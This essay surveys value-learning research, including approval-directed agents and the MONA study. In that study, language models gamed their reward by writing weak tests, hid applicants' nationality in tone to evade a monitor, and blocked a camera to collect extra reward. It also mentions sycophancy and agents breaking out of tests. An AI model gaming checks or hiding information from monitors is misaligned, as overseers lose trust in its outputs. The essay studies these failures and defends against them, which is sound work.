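Another narrow target is approval. In *Approval directed agents*, first published in 2014, Christiano again calls the AI Arthur and the human Hugh, who is the overseer here. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

The rating applies to the action, not its outcome. A goal-directed chess program plays the move it predicts will lead to a win, whereas Arthur plays the move he expects Hugh to rate best. If a brilliant sacrifice looks like a blunder to Hugh even after long thought, Arthur won't play it. Arthur's play is therefore limited by the weaker of the two players, because he makes a move only if it looks good to both.

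Arthur is still useful because Hugh rarely has to rate anything. Arthur predicts the ratings, so Hugh can oversee many such agents while he does something else. The hypothetical Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts can also spend hours on each decision, consult assistants, use powerful computers, or rate small steps such as which line of play to examine next. Billions of small steps that each look sensible could make Arthur a much better player than Hugh.

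Hugh's ratings should also reflect how bad each mistake would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He also thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −100 (invented numbers), the expected rating for driving across is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour.

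Christiano expects approval-directed agents to cope better with mistakes in their design. If someone builds a powerful machine with slightly wrong goals, the machine has a reason to hide the problem and resist correction. But if Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur's behaviour is merely lacklustre, and people would soon notice. Arthur can also help fix his own design if Hugh approves.

### How approval differs from imitation

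Approval-direction resembles imitating an unusual person who deliberates for hours before doing anything. It differs from ordinary imitation in the case of the slow block-stacking robot, whose best imitation of the person was, by some measures, to knock the pile over every time. An approval-directed robot only has to predict how the person would rate stacking the blocks slowly. The rating is presumably high, so the robot stacks them, even though the person has never demonstrated doing it slowly.

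The freedom to take actions that nobody has demonstrated also creates a risk. Suppose Arthur can choose among 1,000 actions, and Hugh would wrongly rate one of them as excellent because he overlooks a danger. If Hugh would never have thought of that action, a copy of him almost certainly won't take it. But Arthur compares the predicted ratings of all 1,000 actions and picks that one. The more actions he searches through, the more likely he is to find one that Hugh would misjudge.

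Christiano's answer is to apply the rule to Arthur's thinking as well as to his actions. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for actions that fool him, so Arthur wouldn't carry one out. Christiano thought the most important question for follow-up research was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent like this without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it. An agent trained only to score well might learn to pursue high ratings by any means, since the scores wouldn't distinguish that from the intended behaviour.

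Predicting approval also avoids dividing a person's behaviour into a planner and a reward function. Arthur only predicts Hugh's ratings, and he can check a prediction whenever Hugh gives a rating. But the ratings depend on when and how someone asks for them. The doughnut buyer might approve of an order at ten to six that he would have rejected at breakfast. Christiano suggests asking what a person would say after a few hours at his desk under completely normal conditions, and warns that much longer reflection might change the person's priorities in surprising ways. Choosing those conditions requires a normative assumption, because no record of the man's ratings shows which of them should count, but the assumption fits in one sentence that people can read and dispute.

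### Testing approval on a language model

A decade later, a team at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. It focuses on hacks that take several steps, where an early step sets up a later one and neither looks suspicious alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such hacks because it gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it.

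MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training gives each action credit only for

r_MONA(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where s is the situation, a the action, r_I the immediate reward and r_A the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer considers useful. What happens afterwards has no effect on the action's reward.

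Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. Two of the settings had two steps each and used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the first, the model had to write ten tests for a small programming problem and then a program that passed them. An automatic grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem well. When asked to determine whether a triangle is isosceles, for example, a model could cheat by testing only isosceles triangles and writing a program that always answers "true". Ordinary training led to this kind of cheating. The model's measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better.

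In the second setting, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. By design, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it described the finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. Changing only the nationality made the model's decisions much less accurate, which shows that nationality was affecting them. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its accuracy.

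The monitor's penalty mattered less than one might expect. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still encoded the nationality secretly, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earns 1 for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The game ends when a camera detects a block going in, but the agent can push one block in front of the camera and then get both into the hole. For illustration, an honest game of 10 steps would earn 0.9, and a dishonest one of 30 steps would earn 1.7. Agents that took more future steps into account learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, the MONA agent had to look further ahead to do the task at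 all. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a planning distance at which it succeeded without cheating.

These results depend on not basing approval on real outcomes. In the loan setting, the researchers also scored each rewritten application by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and measuring how well the copy's decision turned out. The hack came back because the model learned to influence the copy through its tone. A prediction market might fail in the same way, since traders could notice the hidden hint and bet that the application would score well.

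The experiments are good evidence that the method removes the incentive it targets, but weaker evidence about how often it would matter, because the researchers built each setting to contain a tempting hack. They also had two agents bid against each other in auctions, expecting ordinary training to produce collusion. The agents tried colluding but didn't settle into it, so the comparison was inconclusive.

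### What MONA gains and gives up

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that their method can do at least as well as imitation. Suppose the overseer's approval equals the reward that an expert would go on to earn after the action. An imitator does what the expert would do now. MONA picks the action that would turn out best if the expert took over from the next step. One option is to do exactly what the expert would do, so the system never has to accept anything worse:

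V_MONA(s) ≥ V_expert(s)

where V is the total expected reward from situation s onwards. For example, a chess player who blunders in one position but plays well afterwards might see the better move if she could compare how her games went after each option. The theorem assumes that the reward function is correct and that the approval is exact. It therefore shows how to improve on an expert whose goal we already know, and doesn't help us find out what someone wants.

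The drawback is that the system can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and later turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have great difficulty finding such a move, if it could at all. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they think monitoring is enough. They present it as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their tests make it less clear how long monitoring alone will be enough.

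MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, and sycophancy is Farquhar and colleagues' main example. If a flattering answer gets a higher rating as soon as the user reads it, the system doesn't need to plan ahead. One proposal for reducing sycophancy is to show raters a simulation of what happens after someone follows the advice. The woman who wants to resign could then see herself three months later before she rates the answer. Farquhar and colleagues object that this brings outcomes back into the rating, which is how the hack returned in the loan setting. They prefer to rate actions in advance and give the raters better help. But flattery fools raters who judge advice only by how sensible it seems, so a developer may have to decide whether sycophancy or multi-step hacking is worse for a given product.

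### Whether preferences are the right target

All these methods treat people's preferences or ratings as the target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for any AI system with a broad role, however accurately the system learns them.

One of their arguments is that a reward function puts all options on a single scale, but people sometimes can't rank two options at all. Suppose a woman can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician. If the two careers were equal for her, an extra £100 a year as a lawyer would settle the choice. It probably wouldn't, so the careers aren't equal, yet neither is better. A preference learner trained on data in which she chooses each career half the time will assign them equal rewards and then treat the £100 as decisive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single scale works in narrow settings such as buying groceries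 or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort.

Preferences also change. When a person's tastes change because she has learned something, a machine could aim at what she would want if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this helps but doesn't cover every case. Someone may come to love opera by deliberately practising, or stop wanting an education because she never had the chance of one. Her new preferences aren't better informed than her old ones, so a machine can't decide from the facts alone which to serve. A machine that serves whatever she wants at the moment may also have a reason to steer her towards wanting things that are easier to provide.

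Their third argument is that RLHF doesn't really learn preferences. Its raters are usually not the people who will use the system. They answer questions about which response is more helpful, harmless or truthful, so they are judging responses against a standard. Someone can judge that a knife is good without wanting it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should be aligned with the standards appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. For a general assistant, they suggest starting from what makes a human assistant good. A good assistant allows for having misunderstood what a person wants, leaves hard choices to them while helping them choose well, respects their deeper values as well as their immediate requests, and refuses to harm others.

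Changing the description affects what developers should do next, even if it leaves the training as it was. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that existing methods already teach standards of this kind. If developers ask 1,000 raters which review of the business plan is more truthful, and 600 pick the praise, the fitted gap is still 0.41. The model has succeeded if the goal is to satisfy the raters' preferences, but if the goal is to be truthful, the 600 raters made a mistake and the developers should bring in an accountant.

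The same reasoning affects whose judgments count. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Their answers are good evidence of what users enjoy, but not of whether the model ought to write the stories, and the copyright holders might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, a developer who wants to know what is harmful should give more weight to the judgments of the people it targets.

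Other researchers have since developed the argument. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) stresses that developers collect the ratings once, and the finished model keeps acting on them while its users and the world change. Standards have the same problem, because people's ideas of what is harmless also change. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests that standards for a role may sometimes override a person's preferences to support that person better. It also points to methods that let the public deliberate about an AI system's principles and revise them.

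The proposal is also most open to challenge when it overrides a person's preferences, because the standard it applies instead may not be the person's own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide what makes a good assistant, but people disagree about that for much the same reasons they disagree about values. Some would want the doughnut buyer's assistant to mention his diet once and then place the order. Others would call even that nagging, and his doctor might want the assistant to refuse.

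## From 2020: language models as learned models of human reasoning

Language models learn from novels, advice columns and online forums, where people argue about whether mentioning someone's diet is kind or nagging. For most of their training, the models predict the next word or part of a word, and their score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually came next. This is the same score used earlier for the shopping assistant.

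Suppose a man in a story walks out of a bakery with sugar on his chin, and a colleague asks him, "How's the…". A model that has learned only which words are common might predict "weather". To give "diet" a high probability, it has to use an earlier page, where he told her he was trying to lose weight, and something like the idea that she has noticed the sugar and is teasing him. So training rewards whatever helps a model predict how people interpret each other's behavior. If that includes something like the empathy module that Armstrong wanted to give an AI, designers may not have to build one.

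Since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers have been able to test how well language models model human reasoning. They test whether the models can predict what people will do in a given situation, which cognitive scientists call forward modelling, and whether they can infer what people want from what they did, which is called inverse modelling.

### Ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tested the first skill on a large scale in *Centaur*, which appeared in *Nature* the following year. They took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on records of 160 psychology experiments, rewritten as plain text that included the instructions, what each participant saw and what each one chose. The collection, called Psych-101, covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Many of the choices come from gambles, memory tests and slot-machine games in which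 participants learn which machine pays best. They trained the model to predict only the participants' responses, not the instructions.

The researchers kept back 10% of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted their choices better than the original Llama, and in all but one experiment it also beat the specialised models that psychologists had built. The researchers then tested Centaur on experiments that weren't in the training data. One changed the story of a familiar game from spaceships to magic carpets. Another added a third option to a slot-machine game that Centaur had seen with two. A third used logic problems based on the American law school admission test, although Psych-101 contains no studies of logical reasoning.

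The table converts the average scores into the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a participant actually made.

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | None available |

The extra training improved Centaur's predictions in every test, but its predictions about any individual were still far from certain. On the logic problems, it assigned a probability of only about one in five to the participant's actual answer.

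Predicting someone's next choice is easier after seeing all their earlier ones, so Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play whole games, continuing from its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one slot-machine game it earned about as much as people and explored uncertain options to a similar extent. In the spaceship game it reproduced the spread of human strategies, from repeating rewarded choices to planning ahead. In a third game, participants had to predict either another person's moves or those of a computer program with matching statistics. Centaur predicted the people's moves correctly 64% of the time and the program's 35% of the time, and human participants showed a similar pattern.

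Centaur is a rough and partial version of the lookup table in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, and, like the table, it doesn't separate people's mistakes from what they want.

However, psychologists could use Centaur to look for mistake models. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes follow-up work in which researchers refine a simple, readable model of one task until it predicts nearly as well as Centaur. The refined model might show, for example, that people give extra weight to their most recent loss. Someone would still have to decide whether this is a mistake or a reasonable dislike of losing.

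### What the critics dispute

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes the idea that matching people's behaviour indicates that a model works as people do. It warns that hidden regularities in the dataset may explain some of Centaur's success.

For example, suppose participants in a two-option game repeat their previous choice 80% of the time. A program that used only this rule would score about 61% on the measure in the table, without any information about the options or their rewards. Centaur's results when it played games by itself partly address this objection, because a habit of repetition wouldn't reproduce the way people explore, but those tests covered only three games.

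*Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critique about the limits of prediction as explanation, still credits Centaur with valuable contributions, such as putting so many experiments into one format. It also points out that the method spares researchers from designing the model. Evans and colleagues had to decide to include hyperbolic discounting in their planner, but nobody had to make such a decision for Centaur. This helps value learning because Centaur can pick up a bias that no researcher has thought of, though it doesn't label anything it has picked up as a bias.

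### Moral choices and unfamiliar cases

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six further kinds of experiment outside its training data, including moral decisions and economic games. It predicted people's behavior well in all of them, while smaller models and models without the extra training were less consistent. So its training, largely on games and gambles, carried over to at least one set of moral choices.

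A model can fit the data well overall and still make large errors about particular groups. Suppose 90% of the answers to a moral question come from a country where 80% of people say yes, and the other 10% come from a country where 30% do. A model that can't tell the respondents apart gets its best score by giving "yes" a probability of 75%, which is 5 percentage points too low for the first country and 45 too high for the second. Telling the model where each person lives would help, but only if it had learned enough about people there. Since Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, such errors could affect both a machine's predictions and its judgment of what counts as a mistake.

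Predictions about unusual cases are harder to check. If a model predicts that 70% of people would take a drug that permanently removed grief, we can ask people and compare. But many of them will be considering the question for the first time, and their answers may depend on how we describe the drug. A model could predict those first answers perfectly without predicting what they would think after a year of discussion.

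### Too rational about gambles

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested both skills and found that a model can have one without the other. To test forward modelling, they used 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each one. They asked five language models to predict the choices, either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

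They compared the predictions with people's actual choices and with a simple rule of rational choice, which selects the gamble with the higher expected value. (A 60% chance of $10 has an expected value of $6, so the rule selects it over a certain $5.) The table gives the correlations for GPT-4o.

| | With people's choices | With the rational rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering immediately | 0.48 | 0.28 |
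| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People's own choices | – | 0.48 |

When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it predicted that people would nearly always take the better bet, which they don't. The smallest model tested, Llama 3 8B, followed the rational rule much less closely, with a correlation of 0.57. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave predictions that were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

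Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may be partly responsible, because it removes many of the writers' errors from books and articles before publication, but they didn't test this. The problem also seems fixable for predictions of this kind, since in earlier work they cite, further training on the same gambles made a language model's predictions about as accurate as those of machine-learning models built for the task.

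### Inferring wants as people do

For inverse modelling, Liu and colleagues repeated an experiment in which participants saw 47 choices between bags of sweets. Each chosen bag contained a sweet called X, and participants ranked the choices by how strongly they suggested that the person liked X. For example, someone who takes X alone over a bag with two other sweets probably likes X a lot, but someone who takes X when nothing else is on offer might not.

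The language models compared the choices two at a time, in 1,081 comparisons, and the researchers ranked the choices from the results. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 when the model reasoned first and at 0.65 when it answered immediately. In a version with electric shocks, where people choose the least bad option, the correlation was 0.87 when the model reasoned first.

People's rankings of the sweets had a correlation of 0.98 with those of an observer who uses Bayes' rule and assumes a noisy but rational chooser. So people interpret others as more rational than they are, and the language models' interpretations share this bias. In Armstrong's terms, training on text seems to have supplied much of the empathy module, including its errors.

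Suppose a man pays $2 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000, so the ticket is worth $1 on average. An observer who assumes he is rational will conclude that he gets at least $1 of enjoyment from taking part, and a helpful machine that draws the same conclusion might buy him a ticket every week. But people tend to take risks for small chances of a gain, and he may be acting as if his chance were 3 in 1,000. If he doesn't enjoy the draw, each ticket leaves him $1 worse off on average. Most people watching him might draw the same conclusion as the machine, so a test that compares its inferences with theirs might not reveal the error.

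The gap between the skills could also be useful. A machine might infer from everything else the man does that he wants to save money, and so expect him not to buy a ticket. If a more accurate model of his behaviour predicts that he will, he may be making a mistake, and the machine could ask him or show him the odds. But it can't tell from the disagreement alone whether he misjudges the odds or likes the draw, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't distinguish the two.

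Liu and colleagues recommend training one model to match how people behave, for use in simulations, and another to match how people expect others to behave. They suspect that learning from human demonstrations favours the first and learning from human ratings the second. Neither match is quite the goal for value learning, because people make mistakes and fail to anticipate many of the mistakes others make.

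The tests of inference took place in spring 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of economic experiments on several families of language models. Larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences. On tasks about beliefs, the advanced large models often gave rational answers. These were the models' own decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about how the models predict people, but they suggest that greater capability doesn't change every kind of answer in the same way.

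### Adding the planning back

Language models can also fail at inferring wants for more ordinary reasons. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, cite studies in which small changes to a theory-of-mind puzzle caused far more wrong answers. Their remedy combines a language model with the Bayesian method from the maze experiments:

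1. The language model lists possible wants and how likely each one is in advance.
2. For each want, it estimates how likely the person would be to take each available action.
3. The person acts, and the program uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each want.

In the first test, a diner starts in a room where he can see only a Chinese restaurant. He walks on until he can see a Japanese restaurant, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the natural explanation is that he wanted Japanese food most and Chinese food second. If it is open, his walk shows no clear preference.

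When the restaurant was closed, the combined method gave the natural explanation a probability of 48.4%, compared with 1.2% when GPT-4o answered directly and 11.9% when it reasoned in a single reply. When the restaurant was open, the combined method's probability fell to 0.3%. Two other methods for getting language models to reason assigned a higher probability to the diner preferring Chinese food, apparently because he ended up eating it.

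Gelpí and colleagues then used 300 questions about what someone searching an apartment is looking for. The table shows the percentage of correct answers overall and for two of the question types.

| | All questions | Person's beliefs change during the search | Person has a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.0 | 65.0 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4 alone | 34.0 | 2.7 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4 with inverse planning | 67.5 | 80.4 | 46.6 |

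The method nearly brings overall performance up to that of people, but hardly helps when the person has a false belief. This matters for value learning because false beliefs cause many of the mistakes a helpful machine would need to recognise. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do much better without help.

In a final test, an office worker called Carol is planning a birthday dinner for her colleague Alice and watches what Alice eats on four occasions. On three of them, illness or a lack of options keeps Alice from eating what she likes. The combined method gave a total probability of 37.1% to two of Alice's true preferences, for Thai and Indian food. Asked directly, the language model gave them 4.7% and put 62.2% on explanations in which she prefers plain or comforting food. Alice was a language model with known preferences, so the researchers could check the answer against those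 preferences instead of human judgment. This was the kind of check Evans and colleagues had wanted, although Alice was a much simpler case than a real colleague.

The combined method also makes the mistake model easier to see and change. Suppose the program initially assigns equal probability to two explanations, that the doughnut buyer wants to lose weight and that he doesn't care. The language model estimates that he would buy a doughnut on 5% of evenings if he wanted to lose weight and on 70% if he didn't care. After one purchase, the probability that he wants to lose weight falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.70), or about 7%. If a designer raises the 5% to 50% to account for temptation, the result is about 42%. The purchase alone can't show whether 5% or 50% is right, but anyone can inspect the figure and object to it.

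The method is limited to the wants that the language model generates. Gelpí and colleagues warn that some of these may be stereotypes, which could lead to harmful conclusions about disadvantaged groups.

### What GPT-4 changed, according to Barnett

By 2023, GPT-4 could answer many everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think alignment is easier than they had thought.

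Barnett defines "value identification" as obtaining an explicit function that rates how good an outcome is about as accurately as ordinary people would. He says GPT-4 is probably on the way to an adequate solution, meaning one about as good as humans. People would soon be able to describe or show an outcome to such a model and use its answer as the function's output. He thinks MIRI had expected this to be hard, and quotes a 2016 paper by Soares: "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task."

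He denies saying that MIRI expected AIs not to understand human values. He also doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about maximising those values, or that value identification is completely solved. He distinguishes value identification from merely understanding values because a system that understood people's values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 reports its judgments when asked.

### What the MIRI researchers replied

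Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the hard step is getting something into an AI's preferences, meaning what it acts to bring about. Nobody knows how to do that reliably even for a simple goal, and the complexity of human values makes it harder and more dangerous. An accurate account of those values in the AI's predictions helps only a little, which he compared to having better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine.

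Bensinger read the 2016 sentence differently. He thought Soares meant that engineers would have to find the part of an AI's world model that represents a person's preferences and connect it to the AI's own goals. The connection would have to keep working as the AI revised its model, for instance if it went from treating the person as a simple reward function to treating them as a changing collection of cells. The same paper had warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. Bensinger also asked what an AI judge adds, since an AI could always have asked a human. Barnett replied that having the function in a computer is considerably more valuable.

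Soares also objected to the function itself. For him, the hard part of specifying values is finding concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimises for them, and he doesn't think ordinary people can name these directly either. Knowing to call for help when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre is easy by comparison. He suggested pointing the AI at actual people, so that it aims at what careful humans would endorse. Pointing it at a language model's representation of people would probably turn out much worse, because small flaws in the model's process of reflection could lead to large differences in its conclusions.

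The historical dispute is partly about what old papers meant, which Barnett says matters much less than what MIRI thinks now. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Both accept that a system can give good moral answers without acting on them. They disagree more about whether an average person's level of judgment is good enough. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand more. Imitation tends to stop at that level, which would be ample for ordering supper or sorting complaints but looks less adequate for a system that searches for the plan its judge rates highest. Such a search has the same weakness as Arthur's search for the action that Hugh would rate highest.

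### From understanding values to acting on them

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that understanding human values makes it easier to get an AI to care about them. Current AIs learn what helpfulness and honesty mean very early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motivations. Natural selection, in contrast, could never point people's motives directly at genetic fitness. The argument gives a reason to expect some benefit, but doesn't measure how large it is.

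*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* adds that training purely on prediction should produce a predictor, not an agent with its own aims. According to the paper, this has held even as models have grown substantially, though it might still break down. If it holds, a model trained only to predict text may know a great deal about what people want without being inclined to help or harm them. How it acts would then depend heavily on further training, including the preference learning described earlier.

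### A recommender that knows its user's weaknesses

A good predictor of people can also be useful to someone who doesn't have their interests at heart. Gorman and Armstrong, who warned about exploiting people's irrationalities, built a small simulation showing how this could happen. Each day a recommender chooses one of 1,000 videos for a user, and it succeeds if the user watches to the end.

Each video has five features related to what users enjoy, such as the storyline, and five tricks that keep them watching, such as cliffhangers. Users differ in what they enjoy and in which tricks work on them. The chance that a user finishes a video is

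P(finish) = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user's benefit depends only on the preferences and equals 10 − 100Δ_R². A benefit of zero means that the video is exactly as good as whatever else the user would have done. The table compares two invented videos.

| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance of finishing | Benefit if watched |
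|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good film, few tricks | 0.05 | 0.60 | 52% | +5 |
| Weaker film, well-aimed tricks | 0.20 | 0.10 | 74% | −10 |

A recommender that wants the user to finish will choose the second video, although the user would be better off doing something else.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A recommender that knew users' preferences and weaknesses got them to finish videos about 77% of the time and left them with an average benefit of about −2.4. One that chose the video each user would like best got them to finish only about 46% of the time, but gave them an average benefit of about +3.

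Both recommenders had complete information, so the difference came from their objectives. Among the recommenders designed only to get users to finish, the one that started with only the users' preferences did the least harm, but its recommendations got worse as it learned the users' weaknesses from what they watched. The one that started with only the weaknesses did the most harm at first and improved as it learned the preferences.

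The simulation treats weaknesses and preferences as equally effective ways to hold attention, which may not be true of real products. But Gorman and Armstrong cite a real system in which some clicks came from users who couldn't find what they were looking for. Maximising clicks there would have made the search more frustrating.

They conclude that an AI in development should learn as much as possible about people's preferences and as little as possible about their behaviour and irrationalities. This advice conflicts with the plan of learning people's mistakes to correct for them. It is also hard to follow with a language model, which is first trained to predict what people write, including their weaknesses, and only later rewarded for being helpful. The model needs information about the man's weakness for the smell of frying to suggest a different street, so a developer can't easily remove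 that information.

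## From 2024: imitators that do better than the people they imitate

An exact copy of a person performs exactly as well as that person. But language models learn from many people at once, and users can run them in ways that depart from exact copying. Since 2024, researchers have shown that these differences let a model outperform everyone it learned from, at least on some kinds of task.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess. From about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023, they trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

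The researchers had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set to three levels. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. When the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 played their most likely moves, both reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. The third model did no better than the best players in its data.

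### Taking the likeliest answer

Suppose people answer a question correctly 40% of the time and give each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will also be right 40% of the time if it samples, giving each answer as often as people do. If it always gives the most likely answer instead, it will be right every time.

A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how strongly the model favors likelier answers. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1 the model is an exact copy, and as the temperature approaches 0 it gives only the likeliest answer.

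Now suppose 40% of answers are still correct, but the other 60% all contain the same mistake. The table shows how often the model is right in each case.

| Temperature | Wrong answers split 30/30 | Wrong answers all the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

People can be equally accurate whether their errors are scattered or widely shared, and an exact copy of them would match that accuracy. Lowering the model's temperature removes scattered errors but makes a widely shared error more frequent. The model can't distinguish the two cases, because nothing in its training data marks which answers are right.

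Zhang and colleagues prove when this works. They assume k experts who all face the same problems equally often, and a model with unlimited data. The model then learns the average of the experts' answers:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Here fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to problem x. If the model copies the group exactly by sampling from f̄, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so under these assumptions it can't be higher than the best expert's. Sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best expert if and only if always choosing the most likely answer does.

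They describe two cases where an imitator does better than the experts it imitates. In the first, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes answers at random. Suppose the expert plays the best of ten moves 20% of the time and otherwise picks any of the ten at random. The best move then comes up 28% of the time and each of the others 8%, so a model that picks the most likely move is always right. In the second, each expert in a group is reliable on one kind of problem and guesses on the rest, and the test includes at least two of these kinds.

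It is hard for a model to do better than the best person it imitates. If 40% of people always know the answer to a particular question, a model that gives the most likely answer only matches them. It does better than the best person when different people are right about different questions.

### Why two of the chess models improved

Weak chess players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder. If they blunder in different ways, the sensible move may still be the most common one in each position. Zhang and colleagues checked this on 100 games by the model with the limit of 1000, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. The lowest temperature raised the average estimate from 37.8% to 39.95%. The gain was uneven, exceeding five percentage points in some positions, which fits with the model mainly avoiding blunders. The model still picked Stockfish's top-rated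 move only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

The researchers think the third model failed to improve because its data were less varied. In their view, a player rated 1000 is roughly a noisy version of a player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 isn't a noisy version of one rated 2000. The 1500-rated player's errors come from misunderstandings that others at the same level share.

To test this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The variation fell as the rating limit rose. But most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so the measurement mainly covers openings and endgames, and three datasets are too few to establish the cause. The first two models stopped at a rating of about 1500, so there may also be a limit to how well a small model can play without the board position as input.

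Zhang and colleagues also gave several language models reading-comprehension questions and found that lower temperatures improved their answers. This supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the models did better than the people who wrote their training data. The researchers say their results provide no evidence of models finding solutions a human expert couldn't have devised.

### Listening to the right person

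If a hundred people answer a legal question and only two are lawyers, the most common answer may be a popular misconception. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes three ways an imitator can outperform the people it imitates: removing noise, drawing on the right specialist for each topic, and combining what different people know.

They tested all three using a large network of invented facts. They took its structure from Wikidata, an online database, and had a language model replace the real names with fictional ones, so the models they trained couldn't have learned the answers beforehand. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs about these people and places, and some of what they wrote was false.

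In the noise experiment, each expert was right about a random selection of facts and believed something false about the rest. Even when each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly by taking the most likely answer. On a typical question, about 20 experts knew the truth, and the other 80 split among many different wrong answers. When the model sampled at a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

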